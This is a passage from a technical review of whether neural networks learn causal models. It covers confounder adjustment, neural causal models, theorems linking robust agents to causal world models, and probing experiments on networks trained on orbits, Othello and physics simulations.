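Randomisation is the simplest case. Suppose the observer tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to force the left lamp on or off. Nothing inside the panel now influences the left lamp, so any remaining association between the lamps must come from the left lamp's effect on the right. P(Y|X) then equals P(Y|do(X)). A network trained on the new notes would output 0.8 and 0.2 if the left lamp controls the right, and 0.5 and 0.5 under either of the other wirings. To distinguish those two, the observer would also have to force the right lamp on and off. The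 network, the loss and the training program are unchanged, and only the way X got its values is different.

Where an experiment is impossible, researchers can sometimes adjust for a confounder that they have measured. Suppose that half of a population exercises (Z=1), that 80% of those who exercise take a food supplement (X=1), and that only 20% of the others do. Each person's chance of sleeping well is

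P(Y=1|X,Z) = 0.2 + 0.2X + 0.4Z

The supplement therefore adds 0.2 to everybody's chance, and exercise adds 0.4. A survey of 1,000 people would find roughly these numbers:

| Group | People | Sleep well | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, supplement | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Exercise, no supplement | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| No exercise, supplement | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| No exercise, no supplement | 400 | 80 | 20% |

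Of the 500 people who take the supplement, 360 (72%) sleep well. Of the 500 who don't take it, 140 (28%) sleep well. A network trained to predict sleep from the supplement alone would learn these two rates, which differ by 0.44, more than twice the true effect. The excess of 0.24 arises because 80% of supplement takers exercise, compared with 20% of the others.

Now train a network to predict sleep from both the supplement and exercise. It learns the four shares in the table. To find what would happen if everybody took the supplement, average its outputs for supplement users, 80% and 40%, over the whole population, half of which exercises. The result is 60%. The same calculation without the supplement gives 40%, and the difference is 0.2, the true effect. In general, if Z is the only confounder,

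P(Y|do(X=x)) = Σ P(Y|X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z)

where the sum runs over the values of Z. The regression on X alone computes a very similar sum, with P(Z=z|X=x) in place of P(Z=z). It weights the groups by how common they are among people who chose the supplement, while the correct sum weights them by how common they are in the population.

Confounding can also reverse the sign of an effect. In another invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would if no one did. The drug helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills the others. Nobody can observe the resistance directly, but it usually appears as high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with that symptom. Adjusting for blood pressure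 recovers the correct figures of 25% and 40%. It also shows that the doctors were right to favor those patients, because the drug raises survival from 70% to 100% among patients with high blood pressure.

A network that takes every available variable as an input can still get the effect wrong. If the supplement improved sleep only by reducing anxiety, a network that predicted sleep from both the supplement and anxiety would give the same prediction with or without the supplement at any given level of anxiety. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, the variables Z are suitable if X affects none of them and they block every path in the causal graph that connects X to Y and begins with an arrow into X. The data must also include people with and without the supplement at every value of Z. If everyone who exercised took it, the data would contain no record of how they sleep without it, but a network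 would still output a prediction.

In both the randomised and the adjusted case, the fitting is ordinary regression. Regression can therefore estimate causal effects, but training the network doesn't show whether an estimate is causal. Concluding that it is causal requires knowing how X was assigned, or judging that exercise is the only confounder, which a survey alone cannot confirm.

### Building the causal graph into the network

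With only one measured confounder, a researcher can do the adjustment by hand. Xia and colleagues developed a method for more complicated cases, in which the researcher supplies a causal graph. Each variable gets its own neural network, whose inputs are the variable's direct causes in the graph and some random numbers. If the graph shows a hidden common cause of two variables, their networks share a random number. Training adjusts all the networks together until the model generates observations with the same frequencies as the data. To predict the result of an intervention on diet, the researcher replaces the diet network with a constant and runs the others unchanged, as we did with the needle's equation in the barometer example.

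A causal graph isn't always enough to determine the answer. Suppose a doctor says that diet affects blood pressure, that blood pressure doesn't affect diet, and that the two may have a hidden common cause. This rules out one of the four models in the earlier table, but the other three give answers from 21.1% to 64.8%.

The effect becomes identifiable if the researchers also measure how much sodium people eat, and the doctor adds that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium and that the hidden cause doesn't affect sodium directly. The calculation then has three steps:

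1. Nothing confounds diet and sodium, so ordinary regression gives the effect of one on the other. Of the people who eat many vegetables, 25% have a high sodium intake.
2. Diet is the only thing that needs adjusting for when estimating the effect of sodium on blood pressure. The adjusted rates of high blood pressure are 37.5% with low sodium and 75% with high sodium.
3. If everyone ate many vegetables, 0.75 × 37.5% + 0.25 × 75%, or 46.9%, would have high blood pressure.

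This is the true figure, obtained without measuring the confounder. Xia and colleagues proved that if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the data, any neural causal model that follows the graph and reproduces the data gives the correct effect, even if its internal functions differ from the real mechanisms.

The method can also detect when the assumptions are too weak to determine the effect. The program trains two copies of the model to fit the same data, pushing one towards the largest possible effect and the other towards the smallest. If both copies end up with the same effect, the effect is identifiable. Otherwise, the program reports failure instead of an estimate.

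The team tried this on eight small graphs, with 10,000 simulated observations in each trial. In the four graphs where the effect is identifiable, the gap slowly shrank towards zero. In the other four, it grew quickly and stayed wide. In a separate test on the identifiable graphs, the team compared the method with a network that had no causal graph and treated P(Y|X) as P(Y|do(X)). As the number of observations rose from a thousand to a million, that network matched the data more closely, but its estimates of the causal effect remained wrong except in the one graph where P(Y|X) equals P(Y|do(X)).

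These were simulations in which the team knew the correct graph. In real research the graph usually comes from experts, who may be wrong, and a wrong graph can make researchers confident in a wrong answer. Algorithms can sometimes recover parts of a graph from observations, but they need assumptions too. A common one is faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly, like the invisible benefit of treatment described earlier. Even with such assumptions, the data may not determine the direction of the arrows. For example, a chain from X through Z to Y and the reverse chain can generate identical observations.

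*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that causal assumptions alone, even a correct graph, don't determine the effects of interventions unless one also knows how often things occur. For example, someone could know that the left lamp controls the right one without knowing that it succeeds 80% of the time. A language model could therefore learn the right causal relationships from its training text and still give wrong answers about the size of an effect because it has the wrong frequencies.

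### What the theorem does not cover

The hierarchy theorem covers inference from observations of the variables themselves, recorded without intervention, with no assumptions beyond those that define a causal model. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since a causal graph or experimental results can supply the missing information.

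If the observer's notes included a few hundred minutes, labeled as such, in which somebody had forced the left lamp on and off at random, the theorem would no longer prevent a network from learning the effect. The network might still fail to learn it, though. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) reports an experiment with language models in simulated worlds where X and Y are negatively correlated although X increases Y. The experiment raised the share of interventional data in training from 0% to 100% in six steps. The models' accuracy on the direction of the effect was 50% with no interventional data and 40% with only interventional data, with no steady trend in between.

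The theorem also does not cover written statements about causes, the exception Pearl acknowledged in 2023. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives the example of a textbook sentence stating that "an intervention on the middle oscillator decouples the endpoints".

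## Proofs that reliable behaviour under change requires a causal model

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what a network can learn from observations alone. Researchers have also asked what a system must have learned if it already makes good decisions when its surroundings change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system that copes with enough different changes must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its design and training. This implies that a network that has learned only correlations will make bad decisions after at least some changes.

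### Regret and shifts

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well things turned out. The agent could be a doctor judging which patients are at high risk, or a network labelling photographs, with the loss counted as negative utility. A policy is a rule for turning observations into decisions. An agent's regret is the average utility it gives up by not following the best policy:

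δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

Richens and Everitt represent distribution shifts as local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. Forcing a lamp on, swapping its on and off states, and raising every temperature by two degrees are all local interventions. A mixture of local interventions picks one at random with fixed probabilities. For example, it might force a lamp on with probability 30% and otherwise leave it alone. In the simplest case, the agent knows which mixture applies but can't practise under it.

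There are two further assumptions. The agent's decision must not change anything in the environment that affects the utility, and no single policy may be the best one in every environment. Richens and Everitt then prove three theorems:

1. If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph G and the joint probabilities P of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility.
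2. If its regret never exceeds δ, its policies determine an approximate model P′ with |P′(v | direct causes) − P(v | direct causes)| ≤ γ(δ). Here γ(0) = 0, and γ(δ) grows linearly while δ is small.
3. Conversely, anyone who has a causal model whose probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε can work out policies whose regret grows linearly with ε.

The first two theorems hold for almost all decision tasks; as in the hierarchy theorem, the exceptions have measure zero. One exception would be a task where only the average of some quantity matters, and a variable changes the quantity's spread but not its average. Decisions in that task would never depend on the variable, so they could not reveal it.

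Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge these patients' risks correctly without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system that could do the same would need similar knowledge.

### A bet that reveals the wiring

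The panel with two lamps shows how the proof works. A bettor wins 1 unit for correctly predicting whether the right lamp will be on, and nothing otherwise. Somebody forces the left lamp off. Let q be the chance that the right lamp now comes on by itself. The same person will also force the right lamp on with probability p, and tells the bettor what p is. The right lamp will then be on with probability

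p + (1 − p)q

If q is 0.2 and p is 0, the best bet is "off". As p rises, the best bet flips to "on" when this probability reaches 0.5, which happens at

p* = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

For q = 0.2, p* is 0.375. An onlooker who sees the bettor switch at 0.375 can therefore work out that q is 0.2, although the bettor never mentions a probability.

Next, somebody forces the left lamp on. If the left lamp controls the right one, q is now 0.8 and the bettor starts by betting "on". The onlooker can find this value as before, by having somebody force the right lamp off with increasing probability. Under the other two wirings, q is 0.5 whether the left lamp is on or off. The onlooker can therefore tell from the bets whether the left lamp affects the right one, which they could not learn from any amount of passive note-taking. They would need bets on the left lamp to find out whether the right lamp affects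 it, because the theorem covers only variables that affect the payoff.

The general proof repeats this procedure for each variable in turn. It holds the other variables fixed, finds the point at which the agent's decision flips, and calculates the variable's probabilities. If changing one of the other variables alters these probabilities, that other variable is a direct cause. The proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards to their causes. The onlooker must know the utility function and be able to have any variable changed, but needs to watch only the agent's decisions.

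An imperfect bettor, with a regret of up to 0.05 units per bet, may switch at any point where the chance of "on" is between 47.5% and 52.5%. From a switch at p = 0.375, the onlooker can then infer only that q is between 16% and 24%. Doubling the permitted regret doubles the width of the range, to between 12% and 28%. If forcing the left lamp on raised q from 20% to just 22%, the onlooker couldn't detect the effect. For the same reason, the approximate graph in the second theorem may lack arrows for weak effects, although it contains no false ones.

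Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and a decision between two options. A program used the agent's decisions under various interventions to infer which variable affected the other. Even when the agent's regret could be up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the program gave the correct answer about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent's decisions came from the true model, with errors added up to the permitted regret, and not from a trained network. The simulation therefore shows that imperfect behaviour can reveal a causal model, but it isn't evidence that training produces one.

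### Agents that pursue many goals

The agent in these theorems has one task and many environments, whereas Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied an agent with many tasks in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and a world model here is an approximation of P(s′|s,a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other.

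A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every probability P, with an error of at most

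|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 50% and the agent succeeds only half as often as it could. If it maintains that success rate for goals of depth up to 101, the error is at most 10 percentage points. If it does so for depths up to 10,001, the error is at most 1 point. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, even if it is fairly unreliable.

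The proof again relies on a choice between two options. Imagine a button that opens a door on 70% of presses. Before pressing it ten times, the agent must commit to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. For k = 6, the chances are 35% and 65%. For k = 7, they are 62% and 38%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7, and this switch shows that the button works roughly 70% of the time. Longer sequences of presses give a more precise figure.

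The theorem depends on these longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, its policy gives no useful bounds on any of the probabilities. To open the door immediately, an agent needs to know only that pressing the button is its best option, not how often the button works.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption for agents with a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always achieve at least half the best possible chance without knowing anything, so a higher failure rate would prove nothing. For goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

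√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With a failure rate of 10%, goals of depth 201 and a true probability of 50%, this comes to 7.9 percentage points. The earlier formula gives 5.3 points for an agent that never randomizes. Cifuentes also found simpler goals that suffice for agents that never randomize, such as choosing between the door opening r times in a row and staying shut s times in a row. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n rather than 1/√n.

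The bound for agents that randomize also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing at all. Cifuentes attributes this to the theorem defining goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. In the proof, a successful agent only has to judge in advance which outcome is more likely, choose between the two options accordingly, and then move at random until it has made enough attempts. If goals referred to what the agent could observe, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result. The extension to hidden states therefore tells us little about agents with ordinary goals.

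### Predicting the effects of actions

A world model in this sense contains causal knowledge, because actions are interventions, but less than a causal graph. Suppose an agent's only actions are to reset the panel of lamps or to leave it alone. After each reset, the lamps light up with the frequencies in the observer's notes. The agent can learn these frequencies and predict the results of both actions perfectly without knowing whether the left lamp controls the right one. But it could not predict what would happen if somebody reached inside and forced the left lamp on.

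Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A system that follows many different instructions may therefore still fail when the mechanisms in its environment change.

### Whether real systems meet the conditions

These theorems prove that an agent contains a model if it performs well enough, but they don't show that any existing network contains one. Richens and Everitt's theorem has an especially demanding condition, because the agent must have low regret after changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. The neighbour in the barometer example knew nothing about causes, yet made forecasts that stayed accurate after a move to a calmer region. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the neighbour coped with only one kind of change. Richens and Everitt expect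 an agent that adapts to fewer shifts to reveal only part of the causal model.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the condition must eventually fail for agents with many goals. The proof covers agents that never randomize and that decide from the current state and the goal alone. An imperfect agent of this kind will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently long goal. Small weaknesses can add up. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as a perfect one to succeed at each of 100 independent steps is only 37% as likely to complete them all.

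This doesn't refute the 2025 theorem, which concerns goals up to a limited depth and whose proof uses only a small number of them. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that violated its assumptions, in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, where a transition is a step from one state to another by a particular action. For a transition that passes their test, the error is at most

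(1/(1 − 2δ)) × ( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) )

The researchers tried the test in a maze with 625 states. The agents planned their routes using an explicit model built from random exploration, so the experiment only had to find where that model was accurate. The researchers put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agents consistently collected the key and opened the door, but they behaved erratically on the pen-and-paper task and often went round in circles. This suggests that an agent can be trustworthy for some purposes without a good model of everything. But the test requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it can't be used to certify an agent in an environment that nobody else understands.

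Richens and Everitt's result assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred, though real changes often come without warning. The result also covers agents that lack this information. An agent that could cope without the information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so it must have whatever knowledge the easier task requires.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to infer from experience which environment they are in. Suppose two buildings have identical corridors, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that reliably finds the exit in both must remember something that distinguishes the buildings. Yamin and colleagues proved a general version of this for environments that demand incompatible actions in the same state. But the agent's memory need not contain a full model of the environment,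 since remembering "left" or "right" would be enough in the corridor. To reconstruct how an environment works from an agent's memory, they also had to assume that the memory holds enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of additional goals.

Richens and Everitt's theorems also don't cover decisions that change the environment, so they don't apply to most robots or most medical treatment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such decisions. One of its examples is a factory robot that moves around, handles tools and transforms products. The algorithm in an earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), requires an agent that always decides optimally, and it doesn't recover the mechanisms of variables that the agent's decision directly changes.

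An onlooker may be able to recover a model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't use that model. Somebody could write out a table of the best bet on the right lamp for every value of p. An onlooker could work out q from the table, but an agent looking up its bets there would not calculate with q. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Finding out whether it does would require examining the agent's internal workings.

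### Why the theorems don't conflict

Observations can't determine causes, but this is compatible with the result that capable agents must have causal models, because the two results concern different evidence. The bets in the lamp example depend on what happens when somebody forces a lamp on or off, so they contain information about interventions. Richens and Everitt show that such decisions, taken together, contain enough information to answer every question about interventions on the relevant variables. Their theorem doesn't establish how the agent acquired that information. It could have come from experiments, from causal assumptions built into the agent, or from somebody who already knew the answers.

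Together, the theorems imply that no training method can guarantee low regret under every shift if it uses only observational data and makes no further assumptions. Suppose a method could use the observer's notes to train a bettor who did well under every intervention on the lamps. An onlooker could then work out the wiring from the bets, and therefore from the notes alone. This is impossible because all three wirings produce the same notes.

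A little information about the new conditions can be enough to show which variable causes which, even if it doesn't include the answers the network has to predict. Richens and Everitt point out that a network which has learned how two variables are associated could in principle work this out from data on only one of them after a shift in the other. Suppose the network is told that somebody is now forcing the right lamp on, but it gets data only on the left lamp. If the left lamp is on 80% of the time instead of 50%, the right lamp must control the left one.

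## Controlled experiments in which the true mechanism is known

The theorems on world models leave open whether training a network only to predict data gives it such a model. To find out, researchers simulate a system whose laws they know, train a network only to predict the system's behaviour, and then test whether the network has learned the laws. The modular addition network was an experiment of this kind. Unlike with photographs or hospital records, the researchers can work out the right answer to any question about the simulated system, including questions that never came up in training, because they wrote the simulation.

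Several teams have used planetary orbits, because astronomers could predict them long before anyone could explain them. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. That is enough to forecast a planet's position, but it doesn't explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between any two bodies,

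F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers tides and falling objects, about which the ellipses give no information. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's, or neither.

### Good orbits, nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict their next positions. On systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions (an R² above 0.9999).

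The team then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on new examples) to output the force on a planet instead of the planet's next position. For our solar system, the examples gave the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit. If the network had been calculating forces to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough to connect that calculation to the output. But the predicted forces were poor. A much simpler method did well with the same amount of data. It received the true masses, positions and velocities, and copied the forces from the two most similar examples.

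In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the team used symbolic regression to find the law of gravity implied by the network's predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Applied to the simpler method's predictions, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of separate rules rather than a single law.

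The comparison is slightly unfair to the network. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star doesn't depend on the planet's mass, so m₁ can't be inferred from the positions alone, whereas the simpler method was given m₁. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the solar system test they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, and in the larger test they included two true forces from every system they tested the network on. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the movements of both bodies reveal the masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

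### Inductive bias probes

A network might fail on force for reasons specific to that quantity, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which uses many invented quantities.

The simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions, which the team calls a lattice. A network learns to predict sequences of moves (left, right or stay) that start from position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so the same moves are possible from then on. The position is the system's state, meaning everything about the past that matters for the future.

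The probe works as follows:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences labelled in this way.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat the process with 100 different random labellings.

If the network has learned to keep track of positions, it should predict the same label for any two sequences that end at the same position, whatever the labelling. For sequences that end at different positions, its predictions should often differ. The two measures are

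R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB stands for the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for the inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Both measures are needed, because a network that predicted 1 for everything would have a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures in their results so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

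They also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. The state is the position of every disc. The training data listed the moves of 20 million games without describing the board or the rules. The table compares networks that had first been trained to predict moves with networks that started fine-tuning from random weights. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory.

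| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained transformer's top-ranked move in Othello was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet on new tasks defined by the board, it was no better than a transformer with random weights at making consistent predictions for the same board, and it was worse at distinguishing between different boards.

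Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed exactly the same moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for other pairs. When the team fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often misplaced some discs but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The training objective accounts for this, because only the probabilities for the next move affect the loss. A transformer has access to all past moves at every step, so it can ignore details of the board that don't matter yet and work them out later.

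Other results in the same paper are more favourable to the networks. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs, the transformer trained on moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. It also did better on two other questions about the board. So it had learned something about the board that it could apply to other tasks. The probe is a stricter test, because two boards that differ by a single disc have unrelated labels.

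### How design choices change what a network learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure to choices Vafa and colleagues had made in setting up the problem. One was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network received each bin as an arbitrary symbol, so at the start of training it had no information that bins 3,500 and 3,501 were adjacent.

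Liu and colleagues tested whether training had put the bins in order by using a linear readout, a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal activity, with the weights chosen to match the true coordinate. The R² was about 0.86. The network had the rough layout of space but not the detail. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, and the distances were too inaccurate for anyone to recover an inverse-square law from them.

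In a simpler simulation of a single oscillating coordinate, the quality of the readout followed a regular pattern,

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of observations in the training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and training it with squared error avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse results. Liu and colleagues found that this was because the network uses its own earlier predictions as input when it predicts a long stretch of orbit, so small errors build up until the planet crashes into the star or flies off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict the correct next position from slightly wrong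 earlier ones. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every size of training set they tried.

Even then, the network represented ellipses better than forces. What mattered was the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Liu and colleagues fitted linear readouts for the force on the planet and for the dimensions and orientation of its ellipse:

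| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to predict the next one. If the time step Δt is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes at the current position. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. A network with only two positions has to work out the last term, which is proportional to the force. A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through all of them and continue along it.

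The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Choosing between these networks by prediction error would therefore favor the one that represents forces less well. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian network only by restricting the context it could use, and they knew which restriction to impose because they already knew Newton's laws.

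This experiment was also easier than the original. Each system had one planet, and the star's mass never varied, so the network didn't need to learn how mass affects gravity. With a known star, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, so the two descriptions contain the same information. The readouts show only which quantities the network has already calculated. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

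### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original network had learned more physics than Vafa and colleagues found. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it may overwrite the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò and colleagues trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, froze its weights, and fitted a linear readout for the force. They tested the readout on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the range of the training data.

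| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear readout from the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear readout from the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The gap between 0.45 and 0.91 is good evidence that the network had computed something close to the force, because a linear readout is too simple to calculate the force itself. The readout worked best in the tenth of the network's twelve layers. Liu and colleagues had measured how the network represents position at its input, so later layers may correct some of the inaccuracy in that representation.

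It is less clear that the network had learned Newton's law. Symbolic regression on the readout produced several candidate formulas, and the best was roughly

F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…)

where the sine term is a complicated leftover. The inverse-square term doesn't include either mass. The simplest candidate was F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), which makes gravity grow stronger with distance. In a separate test on the real solar system, the readout's correlation with the true force was only about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus the correlation was about 0.8, but the size of the force was off by about 70%.

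Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the later layers most, and that the units that changed most became less closely related to the planet's speed and distance, but not to mass. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which they say every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range. This is plausible for the solar system test, where all the planets share one sun. It doesn't explain the nonsensical formulas, because Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses for the test that produced them. Internò and colleagues also seem to have fitted their readout to 10,000 varied examples, so some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may come from the data rather than the method.

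Their best evidence against using fine-tuning to measure what a network has already learned comes from an experiment in which they trained several networks to predict a simulated supernova, and none did it well. As expected, estimates of the star's internal energy read from the frozen networks had correlations of about 0.2 or less with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71. The network had learned to estimate the energy during the test itself, so anyone who looked only at the second figure would have wrongly concluded that it had learned this in its original training.

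Fine-tuning did little harm, however, in a simulation of turbulent gas, where the correlation was 0.81 after full fine-tuning and 0.83 with a frozen readout. The formula recovered for the gas's internal energy was E ≈ 1.48P, close to the true 1.5P. But the pressure P was one of the network's inputs, so this was a much easier test than working out a force from positions.

### Present, used, and useful for new tasks

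Vafa, Internò and their colleagues appear to contradict each other, but they measured different things:

| Question | Test | Result for the orbit network |
|---|---|---|
| Does its internal activity contain the force? | Fit a linear readout and leave the network unchanged | Approximately |
| Does it use the force to predict orbits? | Alter the activity and see whether the predictions change | Not tested |
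| Does the force guide it on new tasks? | Fine-tune it on a small number of examples | No |

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. For example, a network that predicts storms from air pressure might also contain the day's temperature in its activity. A readout would recover the temperature, but erasing it from the activity would not change the forecasts.

Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves, and its top choice is legal more than 99% of the time, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). It also predicts legal moves in parts of the game that were missing from its training data, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites as evidence that it isn't recalling memorized games. Linear readouts recover the state of the board from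 the network's internal activity. When researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that they had to make the change in several layers, because the network builds its representation of the board gradually and uses it along the way.

Together with the inductive bias probe, this suggests that a network can represent the board and use that representation to choose moves, but not rely on it when learning a new task from 100 examples. The networks were different, so the comparison isn't exact. Vafa and colleagues also cite other researchers who found that an Othello network's calculations looked like a collection of rules of thumb. This fits the other findings, since rules of thumb could produce a fairly accurate representation of the board.

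Larger networks also use some of the physical information they contain. In *Physics Steering* (2025), Fear took Walrus, a large network trained on physics simulations, and subtracted its activity in one type of flow from its activity in a contrasting type. Adding this difference back while the network made predictions could create or remove vortices, strengthen or weaken diffusion, and speed up or slow down the simulation.

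Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied three video generators with 5 to 14 billion weights. They ran simulated videos of rolling, colliding and flying objects through each network and fitted linear readouts to its activity. These readouts recovered quantities such as speed, direction and the strength of gravity much better than readouts from the network's input did. For gravity and launch angle, the R² was at least 0.4 higher even when the input was cleanest. The team also used the readouts to choose how to alter the activity. By changing it along the direction that encodes which way a ball is rolling, they could make the ball roll the other way. They report this test only for rolling direction. Videos from such generators still often break basic physical rules, so a network can encode physical quantities, and use at least one of them, without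 behaving reliably.

A network may also fail to add new facts to its representation. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. The networks received only arbitrary codes for the cities, not their coordinates. After a network had trained on seven kinds of question, its activity contained a recognisable map of the world.

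Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. If the network had placed the new cities on its map, it should have been able to answer every other kind of question about them too. Training on angles improved its answers to the other kinds of question, but after training on distances it could use the new cities only to answer questions about distance. This resembles Pearl's complaint that ChatGPT has no model into which new knowledge could fit, except that this network had a map, and the result depended on which kind of question was used for fine-tuning.

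### Recovering causes from time series

The orbit experiments concern the form of a law. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that a network trained to predict can reveal which variables affect which, if the data are a time series and certain assumptions hold.

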